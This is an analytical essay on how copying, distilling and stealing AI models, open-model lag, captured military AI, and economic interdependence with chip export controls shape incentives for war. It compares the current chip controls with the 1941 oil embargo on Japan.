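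Jones and Tonetti (2020) extend the argument to data in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. Many firms can use the same driving records or medical files at once, so society may gain if firms share them widely. But a firm may hoard its data if it fears that a competitor will use them to displace it. Armies have a similar reason to hoard. An army with years of drone footage could give copies to ten allies and still have its own, but an enemy who obtained a copy could work out what the army's software recognises and misses.

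Existing data is easy to copy, but new data keeps coming from particular places and people. An occupier who runs a city's cameras and phone network gets this new data continuously, while a spy would have to keep stealing it. This gives territory some value as a source of data, though probably not much, because records of one city's traffic and phone calls would be more useful for policing that city than for training a frontier model.

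### One terabyte, and the chips to run it

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is about that size, according to Epoch AI. A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte and costs a few hundred dollars at most, while the data centres where companies train frontier models cost tens of billions.

Running the copy takes much more equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes at least 13 chips, and an operator would probably use 16. Suppose those 16 chips together produce 10,000 tokens a second, and 10 million people use the model at an even rate around the clock.

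| Daily use per person | Tokens a day in total | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens (some questions and answers) | 100 billion | 1,900 |
| 100,000 tokens (regular office work) | 1 trillion | 19,000 |
| 1 million tokens (software agents busy all day) | 10 trillion | 185,000 |

At the assumed speed, someone with a perfect copy of the model but only 16 chips could serve about 86,000 people who ask a few questions a day, or about 860 whose agents work all day. These estimates leave out the spare chips needed for peaks in use. Copying the model costs little, but chip time used for one person isn't available to others.

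### How capability spreads without an army

Publication is the easiest way for algorithms to spread. Gundlach and colleagues credit most of the frontier's efficiency gains to two advances, the transformer in 2017 and the corrected balance between model size and data in 2022. Google's researchers published both, so developers everywhere could use them for free. Laboratories have since become more careful about what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method.

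Companies can acquire unwritten knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Liang Mong-song, once a senior research manager at TSMC, became co-chief executive of China's SMIC in 2017, and two years later SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips. He was not the only reason, but he had already done at other companies what SMIC was trying to do. The former employer loses an engineer who is hired away, whereas it would still have the original of a copied file.

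Developers of open models can't take back the weights they release. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people can remove the safeguards from released weights, pass copies on and run them where nobody can monitor them. A government that relies on an open model also doesn't have to worry that a foreign supplier will switch it off.

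Owners of closed models can lose part of the weights' value even if they keep the weights secret, because they sell the model's answers and other developers can train on them. Training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that Google's fast, cheap Gemini Flash models are distilled from larger Gemini models.

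Chinese developers also use American models to train their own. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to teams short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query.

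American companies and officials object to the scale of the practice and to the deception they say it involves. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused those companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation", as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry denied it and replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*

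Sixteen million exchanges is little data by the standards of AI training. At 2,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the 10 trillion or more that developers use to pre-train a large model. Distillation on that scale could teach a model particular skills, such as programming, but the developer would still need to do the rest of the training on its own chips.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources have a stake in the answer, and the evidence from testing is ambiguous.

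The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports signs of distillation in a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model does well on general tests, but it scored 32% on a benchmark of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, against 76% for the leading American models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks in its public products, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would have seen few examples of them, which would explain the weakness.

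But the explanation fits Z.AI's GLM-5.2 less well, although the US agencies accuse that company too. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but one from February 2026 in cyber skills. It was therefore closer to the frontier where a distilled model ought to be weakest. CAISI also warns that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers, but these tests can't show how much.

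Theft is the hardest route to measure, because the owner still has the files and may never notice. In late February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. A year later, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking more than 500 confidential files, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him. The files described Google's AI chips and data centres rather than any finished model, so they would have been useful to somebody who wanted to build such equipment.

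### How far behind the open models are

How far open models lag behind the frontier is a rough guide to how long a frontier capability stays exclusive. Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI have measured lags ranging from 3 to 10 months. The leading open models come mostly from Chinese companies, so the lag is also some indication of how China compares with the United States in AI.

| Source | What it tested | Open models | Lag |
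|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 | 8 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber skills | Several | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

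AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but got only as far as a model nearly seven months older in the simulated attack. AISI puts less weight on the second result because it ran fewer tests of that kind and because a model can get stuck for lack of either cyber skill or long-range planning.

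The four-month figure for general ability is probably too low. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. An online analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compared public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals and so exaggerate the gap.

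An average can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest gains in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI says its figures don't predict whether open models will make similar gains. Kimi K3, which came out that summer, completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest publicly available closed model succeeded in six or seven.

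Followers may need far less compute than the leaders did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 operations. The model scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4 had six months earlier with about 86 times as much compute. Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute for its score, and GPT-5 did slightly better with perhaps 11 times Kimi's compute. Epoch AI calls the estimates for both American models speculative. Even so, a state that can accept being half a year behind can reach the same level with a small fraction of the hardware.

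### Does copying make conquest pointless?

Spying costs much less than invading. An intelligence service that spent $1 billion a year for ten years would have spent about a sixth of what the fighting alone cost in the earlier example of the conquered province. Victims also usually respond more mildly to spying than to invasion. In July 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and trade blacklists over distillation, but the two countries' presidents were still planning to meet at a summit in Shenzhen that November.

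The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known precedent. Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. It got the design without an invasion, but it still had to build its own reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium, just as a state with stolen weights needs its own chips.

Unwritten knowledge limits what spies and readers can copy. The sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser in the early 1970s. He found that none succeeded from published papers alone, and that those that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built one. Unwritten ideas can even disappear. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of concrete, which people had to reinvent after the Romans' knowledge of it was lost.

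A thief needs less of this skill to use stolen weights than stolen methods, because the model already works. But weights become outdated quickly, and the thief may not know how to make the next version. *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI* similarly distinguishes between having weights and being able to train a leading model. It argues that this ability depends more on large datasets and computing clusters than on talent or new designs, and that efficient models such as DeepSeek's change this only slightly. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

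A government can't take the lead in AI by copying alone, since copies leave out engineers' unwritten knowledge. Conquest wouldn't solve this problem either because, as Brooks argues, an occupier has at least as much trouble as a copier in getting that knowledge from unwilling engineers. Hiring the engineers works better than copying or conquest.

The more serious objection, which follows from Romer's mathematics, is that copying a model makes every chip more valuable, even though it removes the reason to capture the building where the model was trained. Suppose a state has 20,000 chips and a mediocre model that produces 50 units of useful work per chip. If it copies a better model that produces 100, its output doubles, and so does the value of each additional chip. Good models that anyone can copy therefore increase the demand for hardware, and they give a state that can't buy or make chips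 a stronger motive to seize them. They don't make seizure more likely to succeed, because a captured data centre or chip factory is still difficult to run.

Increasing returns also make being first more valuable. A $5 billion training run costs $100 per user if 50 million people use the model and $10 if 500 million do. The developer with the most users can charge less or earn more, and can spend the extra profit on its next model. States fear that a leader could use its best model to speed up its research and stay ahead permanently.

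Copying reduces the fear of a rival's lead, because a lead that lasts six months is worth less than a permanent one. Whether it removes the fear depends on what the leader could do in six months. A rival can safely wait if the leader could do little more than sell more software, but not if the leader could disable the rival's defences in that time. Security tight enough to prevent all copying protects a laboratory's lead, but it also gives a rival more reason to worry about that lead.

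Copying a model makes it very hard to eliminate. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying the files at any one site, independently of the others. A model stored at only one site has a 10% chance of surviving. With copies at ten sites it has a 65% chance, and with fifty it is almost certain to survive. A government determined to leave its rival with no copy might decide that bombing wasn't enough and that it had to occupy and search the country. Even then it could never be sure it had found every copy, and if the model's weights were open, the search would be futile. Destroying the chips would do more to limit a rival's use of its models, though how long an attack could delay a whole AI programme is a separate question.

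### Captured military AI

Armies already capture AI in small quantities when drones with recognition software come down on the enemy's side of the front. The law of armed conflict has long let armies take and use enemy military equipment, and the Hague Regulations of 1907 allow an occupying army to seize movable state property that is useful for military operations. In the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026), Samuel White, a researcher in military law, sees little reason to treat the software in a captured drone differently from the drone itself. On his reading, the captor may extract the model, study it and adapt it.

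White thinks AI changes what a captor gains from capturing a weapon. A captured tank remains one tank even after repairs, but a captor can retrain a captured model on new data, adjust it for different terrain or put it into weapons unrelated to the original one. He compares this to acquiring an institution's experience rather than a piece of property.

A captured AI model can be put into use faster than a captured machine can be copied. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan and Japanese-held Manchuria. Soviet engineers took one apart and built a copy, the Tu-4, which first flew in 1947. This took about three years, and Soviet factories then had to build every aircraft. A captor that already had suitable drones could install a captured model on thousands of them much faster, provided their cameras and chips were similar enough to those of the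 captured drone. It could also test the model for mistakes and learn how to hide from enemy drones that still use it.

White points out that a captured weapon may contain only a small part of the system. Many military models run on distant servers and rely on data that the owner keeps updating, so a downed drone might yield little more than a camera and a radio. But soldiers who overrun a command post could find servers with many usable models, even if they captured no weapons. White analyzes what the law permits and gives no case in which an army has put a captured model back into service.

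The captor may also have to carry out a legal review of the model. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. White argues that if the captor has retrained the model on different data, the original owner's review may be of little help, and the altered model may count as a new weapon that needs its own review.

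A state does not need to conquer a province to get the enemy's military software. It needs one working device for a few hours, and it will capture plenty of those in any long war. A raid on a headquarters also becomes more attractive than before. Owners can protect their best models by running them only on servers at home, but the weapon then depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

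## Whether economic interdependence restrains or provokes war

A state that copies a good AI model still needs chips to run it, and most states buy those chips, or the machines that make them, from abroad. This creates economic interdependence, meaning that both states would be worse off if their trade stopped. Liberals since Montesquieu and Kant have argued that such ties keep states at peace, an idea known as the commercial peace. Critics reply that a state that needs another's goods also has to worry about losing them, and may fight to end its dependence.

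### How trade might keep the peace

The simplest argument that economic interdependence restrains war is that states would lose income from trade by fighting. If two states each earn $10 billion a year from trading with each other, and a war would end that trade, each has $10 billion a year more to lose by going to war.

Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001), in *Investing in the Peace*, object that the other side can exploit this fear. In their example, states A and B compete over $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war for it. War costs A $20, so A expects $30 from fighting. War costs B somewhere between $0 and $40, and only B knows how much. If A offers B $30, B accepts if its cost is above $20 and otherwise fights. Now suppose each side also earns $10 from trade while they are at peace. A can cut its offer to $20, because B also gets $10 from trade if it accepts. B then fights in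 the same cases as before, so trade gets A a better deal but doesn't make war less likely.

The example is flawed because A isn't making its best offer. Without trade, A's best offer is $40, which B rejects only if its cost is below $10, so the chance of war is 25%. With trade, $40 is still A's best offer, because A would also lose $10 in a war and a lower offer isn't worth the risk. B now accepts $40 whatever its cost, so the chance of war falls to zero. If only B gained from the trade, A would lower its offer to $35, and the chance of war would be 12.5%. The prospect of losing trade can therefore discourage war, though less effectively when only one side depends on the trade.

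Gartzke and colleagues think trade also keeps the peace by letting states prove their resolve without fighting. A government's threat to fight may be a bluff, but it is easier to believe if the government gives up profitable business, because a bluffer would not want to lose that business. Political scientists call this a costly signal. During a dispute with Germany over Morocco in 1911, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks, which set off a financial crisis and threatened the German currency. Germany gave way that November. In 1956, after Britain and France attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, the United States began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to International Monetary Fund reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

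Britain may have stopped because it was running out of money rather than because it had learned how strongly Washington felt. Either way, a financial threat took the place of a military one. But a state can signal its resolve this way only while it still has trade to cut. The United States can't show its resolve over Taiwan by stopping sales of EUV machines to China, because China already can't buy them.

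Business lobbies might also restrain governments. Nvidia, for example, has publicly opposed American limits on its sales to China, and a company with that much at stake would presumably oppose a war too. Gartzke and colleagues describe the political scientist Etel Solingen's argument that groups in favour of open economies can support one another across borders until their governments have less to fight about. They also describe Paul Papayoanou's argument that a state defending the existing order finds it harder to confront a challenger if its own companies earn money in the challenger's country. American firms' interests in China may therefore make the United States less likely to attack, but they may also make Beijing less afraid of an American response.

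### Counting disputes

In the 1990s John Oneal and Bruce Russett became the best-known defenders of the commercial peace with statistical studies of pairs of states. They mainly studied neighbours and pairs that included a major power, from 1950 to 1985. For each pair and year, they recorded whether the two states had a militarized dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force, including war, and compared this with trade between the two as a share of national income. Pairs that traded more had fewer disputes, and among neighbours trade mattered more than democracy, economic growth or alliances.

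Gartzke and colleagues reran a version of this analysis on 20,990 pair-years and found that some of the 947 pair-years of dispute in one version of the original data were mistakes. For example, the data had the Soviet Union and Thailand in dispute from 1964 to 1975 because both took part in the Vietnam War dispute, although the Soviet part ended more than two years before Thailand's began. Counting only the year in which each dispute started left 622 pair-years. After making this change and adjusting for how long each pair had been at peace, they found that trade still seemed to reduce disputes, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

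Investment was a better predictor of peace. For two neighbours without an alliance, the yearly risk of a new dispute fell from 1.05% to 0.28% when foreign investment and openness to capital were each one standard deviation higher. But only 2,133 pair-years had the necessary data, and countries that keep good investment statistics are probably more peaceful anyway.

Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found instead that trade made conflict more likely, using data from 1870 to 1938. Much of the disagreement comes from how she measured dependence. Suppose a fairly closed economy of $100 billion has $4 billion of foreign trade, half of it with one neighbour. An open economy of the same size has $100 billion of trade, $10 billion of it with one neighbour. As a share of total trade, which is close to Barbieri's measure, trade with the neighbour is 50% for the closed economy and 10%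 for the open one, so the closed economy appears more dependent. As a share of national income, which Oneal and Russett used, it is 2% for the closed economy and 10% for the open one, so the open economy appears more dependent. The second measure seems better, because a state that hardly trades would lose little trade in a war even if all of it were with the enemy.

Oneal and Russett replied that trade was associated with more conflict only among pairs of states that were not neighbours and did not include a major power. Barbieri also left distance out of her analysis, which can make trade appear to cause conflict because neighbours both trade more and fight more.

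Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, studied how two states' trade with everyone else affects the risk of conflict between them. A state with many other trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. They tested this on 223,788 observations from 1950 to 2000, each covering one pair of states in one year. They compared disputes with trade four years earlier to reduce the chance that the disputes themselves had depressed trade. Their controls included past conflict, alliances, democracy and voting at the United Nations. For states less than 1,000 kilometres apart, they estimated how different the yearly risk of military conflict would have been in 2000 if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

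| Trade between 1970 and 2000 | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| Both kinds grow, as they did | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two states stays at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with the rest of the world stays at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both kinds stay at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalization therefore raised the risk of conflict between nearby states by about a fifth, even though trade between the two states lowered it. For states more than 2,000 kilometres apart, neither trade with each other nor trade with other countries made much difference. The evidence that direct trade reduces conflict is also weaker than the evidence that trade with other countries increases it. The effect of direct trade was only marginally significant in the main analysis, and it disappeared when Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time. They suspect that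 poor records of trade between hostile states partly explain this.

A more recent study, *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, uses data from 1962 to 2014 and tries harder to separate cause from effect. As air transport improved relative to shipping, trade rose more between some countries than others, for reasons largely unrelated to their politics. Where better air transport increased trade, conflict became less likely and less intense.

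Taken together, the studies suggest that direct trade makes peace modestly more likely, though by less than many liberals claim. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22% in 2017 to about 13% in 2024, even as its exports to the world kept growing, and on this evidence that decline would weaken the restraint on war between the two countries. But the studies treat all goods alike, so a billion dollars' worth of shoes counts as much as a billion dollars' worth of lithography machines. They also include no war between two nuclear powers that trade as much as the United States and China do.

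### What a state expects to happen next

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) that both camps overlook expectations about future trade. In his view, a dependent state acts on the trade it expects to have rather than the trade it has now. Dependence encourages peace if leaders expect to keep their access to markets and materials, but gives them a reason to attack if they expect to lose it.

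A simplified version of the theory is:

value of peace = p × G − (1 − p) × L

- p is the probability that trade continues.
- G is what the state gains if it does.
- L is what the state loses if trade stops. It can be large, because an economy built around imports can't easily do without them.

The state then compares this value with what it expects from war. In the table, war is worth −20 points. The moderately dependent state has G = 50 and L = 40, and the heavily dependent state has G = 100 and L = 80.

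| Probability that trade continues | Peace, moderate dependence | Peace, heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 | 82 |
| 60% | 14 | 28 |
| 30% | −13 | −26 |
| 10% | −31 | −62 |

When trade has a 90% chance of continuing, the heavily dependent state has more reason to keep the peace than the moderately dependent one. At 30%, the heavily dependent state prefers war, while the moderately dependent state doesn't. The heavily dependent state begins to prefer war when the chance falls below 33%, and the moderately dependent state when it falls below 22%. A state that relies heavily on imports can therefore become dangerous while trade still has a fair chance of continuing.

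States can also replace what they import. If the heavily dependent state could build its own industry with a net loss of 10 points, it would choose that over war whatever the value of p. An embargo is therefore most dangerous when the target has no substitute that will be ready in time.

Copeland's theory is harder to test than the older ones because expectations are hard to observe. A historian who knows that a state attacked may read pessimism into its records because pessimism seems to explain the attack. Cabinet papers can reduce this problem for past wars, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership has comparable papers on how Beijing expects the chip trade to develop.

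Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the standard example of economic dependence provoking war. Japan got about four-fifths of its oil from America. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, Washington froze Japan's assets and stopped nearly all oil sales, and Britain and the Dutch colonial government took similar steps. Japan had enough oil for less than two years of war, so its navy grew weaker with every month of delay. Its leaders could have regained those supplies by withdrawing from China, as Washington demanded, but they refused. In December they attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering while they conquered Southeast Asia, including the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

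In Copeland's terms, the chance of continued trade (p) was close to zero and the loss from being cut off (L) was huge. Having oil fields to seize made war more attractive to Japan. Japan captured the fields, and its engineers got many of the wells working again. But American submarines and aircraft then sank the tankers, and by 1945 almost no oil was reaching Japan.

### Inputs that conquest can't capture

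A chip factory is much harder to restart than an oil well. Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten base a newer version of the commercial peace on this difference in their journal article *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). A value chain is the series of steps, often in many countries, that turns raw materials into a finished product. They argue that trade within complex value chains deters war much better than ordinary trade, because a conqueror who captures one step still lacks the inputs that earlier steps supply. Brooks had made a similar point about dispersed production, but Pham and Scholten apply it to crises between states and to particular goods.

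*The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) uses chips as its main case. It argues that China would have a good reason to invade Taiwan if TSMC needed only Taiwanese inputs, but TSMC depends on suppliers in several other countries. The paper calls this arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. By its reasoning, $1 billion of irreplaceable exports protects a country more than $10 billion of ordinary steel exports.

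Their argument changes what Copeland's theory predicts for chips. If conquest can't restore a state's access to chips, a state that goes to war over them still suffers the loss L, plus F, the losses from fighting. War is then worth −L − F, which is worse than peace even if trade is certain to stop. With L = 80 and F = 30, the heavily dependent state would get −110 from war and −80 from peace with trade completely cut off. Attacking to get the chips would therefore be irrational, though a state might still attack to deny them to a rival.

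That leaves out states with other reasons to fight. If Beijing wants Taiwan for political reasons, the prospect of Taiwan's factories sitting idle would restrain it less than the fear of losing imports it still receives, such as spare parts, design software or older machines. Pham and Scholten treat the factories' dependence on foreign inputs and China's dependence on foreign goods as one deterrent, but export controls directly weaken only the deterrent that comes from China's dependence.

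Pham and Scholten tested their theory by using qualitative comparative analysis to study whether international crises escalated. This method sorts cases by the conditions they share and looks for combinations that go with an outcome. Suppose the two states shared complex value chains and had similar military strength in 20 crises, and 18 of those crises ended without fighting. The combination then has a consistency of 0.9. If 90 crises in the whole dataset ended without fighting, the combination covers 18 of them, or 20%. Pham and Scholten conclude that value chains, on the whole, favour peace.

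The method suits a theory in which trade matters only alongside other conditions, but it can't show that value chains caused the peace, because states that expect to fight each other may avoid building supply chains together. A study of crises also leaves out disputes that trade may have calmed before they became crises. Results can change with the level of trade that researchers count as high. Supply chains as complex as those for chips are only a few decades old, so few crises can have tested them. The case study of Taiwan shows how the mechanism could work, but the fact that China hasn't invaded is weak evidence that it does.

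Solingen reaches a similar conclusion about trade in East Asia. According to the American Academy in Berlin, she argues that complex value chains bind states more closely than older kinds of trade did, and that protectionism, trade wars and economic coercion now threaten those chains.

Pham and Scholten warn that governments are weakening this protection. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, which would make a war less damaging to China. Reshoring, or moving production home, could make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten prefer "friendshoring", which spreads production among allies, and they count a TSMC factory in Arizona as friendshoring if it still relies on suppliers elsewhere. They also want export controls limited to technology with direct military uses, with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them.

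They admit that this advice depends on when war over Taiwan is most likely. Lasting interdependence may be worth more than a temporary technological lead if the danger is spread over many years, but a lead now could be the better choice if the danger is greatest in the next few years. They cite estimates that China won't have a working EUV machine of its own before 2030. They are probably right that controls without a stated way out are a mistake. Their broader case against reshoring is weaker, since a United States with no chip production of its own might have to give in to a blockade.

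### Russia's trade with Europe

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is an obvious problem for the commercial peace theory. Wood (2026) notes in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* that Russia supplied about 40% of the European Union's natural gas imports at the peak. European governments had hoped for decades that energy trade would make Russia more cooperative. It invaded anyway and then sharply cut gas deliveries, forcing Europe into an expensive search for other supplies.

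Pham and Scholten reply that Russia traded the wrong kind of goods for interdependence to restrain it, because it sold energy, which it could redirect to other buyers with manageable disruption. They add that Ukraine had old-fashioned resources that a conqueror can use, including gas, farmland and neon. Russia did redirect much of its oil to India and China, but gas is harder to redirect because it depends on pipelines. Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years for 2023.

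Their account of Russia's motives is less convincing. Vladimir Putin's stated aims concerned Ukraine's government, its ties to the West and its identity as a nation. Seizing Ukraine's neon industry would also have gained Russia little. Before the war, two Ukrainian companies purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon, but much of the gas was collected at Russian steelworks. When both companies stopped production in 2022, chipmakers drew on their stocks and found other suppliers.

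Russia was also a buyer in the chip supply chain, and its weapons used many foreign chips. If chokepoints deter war as well as Pham and Scholten believe, that dependence should have discouraged Russia from invading Ukraine. After the invasion, the G7, Taiwan and South Korea banned nearly all chip exports to Russia, according to *Navigating the Great Game of Chokepoints* (2024), from the Dutch think tank HCSS. Russia kept getting chips through traders in other countries, at higher prices. It may have expected to find such routes, or expected sanctions as mild as those that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014.

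Copeland's theory doesn't explain the invasion easily either. Russia was about to sell more gas to Germany through a new pipeline, Nord Stream 2, so it had no obvious reason to fear that Europe would soon stop buying. A supporter could argue that Russia's trade prospects were worse in the longer term, since Europe planned to give up fossil fuels and Ukraine was moving its trade towards the European Union. But Russia, unlike Japan, was not responding to a cutoff of vital imports. Moscow most likely invaded because it expected a quick victory and cared more about Ukraine than about trade. One war can't refute a claim about averages, but this one shows that a government can accept very large economic losses.

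### Who controls the hub

States can also use interdependence as a weapon, as Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to run through a few central hubs because that is efficient. A government can exploit a hub against other countries if it has legal authority over the hub and officials able to use that authority.

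A state with authority over a network's hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, has served both purposes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials obtained its data to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks.

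The chip supply chain is a similar network. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, which lets it restrict who may buy from factories in other countries. In 2020 it used the rule to stop TSMC, in Taiwan, from making advanced chips for Huawei.

Farrell and Newman argue that states at the center of a network may be able to hurt others while losing little themselves. This corrects the common view that interdependence restrains each side because both would lose. Similarly, in the earlier bargaining example, trade prevented less fighting when only B gained from it.

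Coercion through supply chains is usually said to work only for a while, because its targets look for other suppliers, but a target can still be heavily dependent a decade later. In 2010, during a dispute over islands that both China and Japan claim, Chinese exports of refined rare earths to Japan stopped for a time. *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute, gives this as an example of supply chains used for coercion. Japan then built up stocks and helped to finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. The coercion sped up diversification, but Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell only from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

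### Chips, rare earths and the comparison with 1941

The United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan imposed their own controls on equipment. Since then the United States has loosened some controls and tightened others. According to Pham and Scholten, the Trump administration lifted restrictions on chip design software in July 2025. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more capable than the H100, case by case. By June it had cleared the H200 for about ten Chinese companies, including Tencent and ByteDance, with a surcharge on the sales. In November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to chips made with older processes.

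China has used its own chokepoint, rare earths, in return. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short. That October it claimed authority over certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences. The United States suspended a rule that had extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

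On Copeland's theory, this back-and-forth has mixed effects, because loosening restrictions gives Beijing some reason to expect future access, but each new restriction weakens it. Both governments now have good reason to treat any supply they get from the other as temporary.

People who worry about the chip controls often compare them with the US oil embargo on Japan in 1941, though the comparison fits better in some respects than in others.

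| | Oil for Japan, 1941 | AI chips for China, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign supply | About four-fifths from one country | Most of the best chips and machines |
| Extent of the controls | Nearly total | Partial, with frequent changes |
| Immediate effect | Stocks run down every day | Existing chips keep working |
| Deadline | Less than two years | None |
| Domestic substitute | A little synthetic fuel | Weaker chips, with production growing |
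| Conquered supply | Wells that engineers could restart | Factories that need foreign inputs |
| Way out | Withdraw from China | No clear condition |
| Military situation | Already at war in China | At peace |
| Nuclear weapons | Neither side | Both sides |

China's situation resembles Japan's mainly in its politics. In both cases a rising power depended on its main rival for something its armed forces needed, and the rival restricted the supply and got friendly countries, including the Netherlands, to do the same. Each target could also conclude that its rival wanted to keep it weak permanently. China has even less idea than Japan did of what would end the restrictions, which supports Pham and Scholten's request for clear conditions.

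The physical differences between oil and chips matter more. Without oil Japan's navy could not move, so its leaders had a date after which they could no longer fight, and the oil fields to the south seemed to solve their problem. Beijing has no such date, because a laboratory without new chips falls behind only gradually. Taiwan's factories would not solve its problem, and it can invest in domestic chips, as it has chosen to do. The embargo of 1941 is therefore a good warning about controls that corner an opponent, but weak evidence that chip controls will lead China to attack Taiwan for its chips.

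Similarly, few people expect the United States to attack China over rare earth magnets, because Washington can pay for mines and refineries elsewhere and has begun to do so.

It is less clear how much of China's progress towards self-sufficiency the controls have caused. Beijing made domestic chips a national goal in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the controls of 2022. But because of the controls, Chinese companies that used to prefer Nvidia's chips now have to consider whether they will be able to buy them next year. Huawei's revenue from AI chips has grown quickly, and each sale to a Chinese customer helps it improve its next chip.

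If China made all its own advanced chips, it would no longer have to fear being cut off from foreign supplies, so the kind of war Copeland describes would become less likely. But China would also have less to lose from sanctions if it decided to take Taiwan for other reasons. Which effect matters more depends on why Beijing would fight. Given its long-standing claim to the island, the weaker deterrent effect of sanctions looks like the greater danger.

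## Attacks that destroy compute or cut its supply

Export controls keep new compute from a rival without violence. Drones and missiles can also cut off new supplies, and they can destroy compute the rival already has. Denying a rival compute is easier than seizing it, because the attacker doesn't need engineers, spare parts or a garrison to hold it and keep it running. Data centres are also fragile, which makes them less valuable to capture and easier to destroy.

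The attacker's calculation looks roughly like this:

net gain from denial = w × (K + L × m × (1 − s)) − (M + R)

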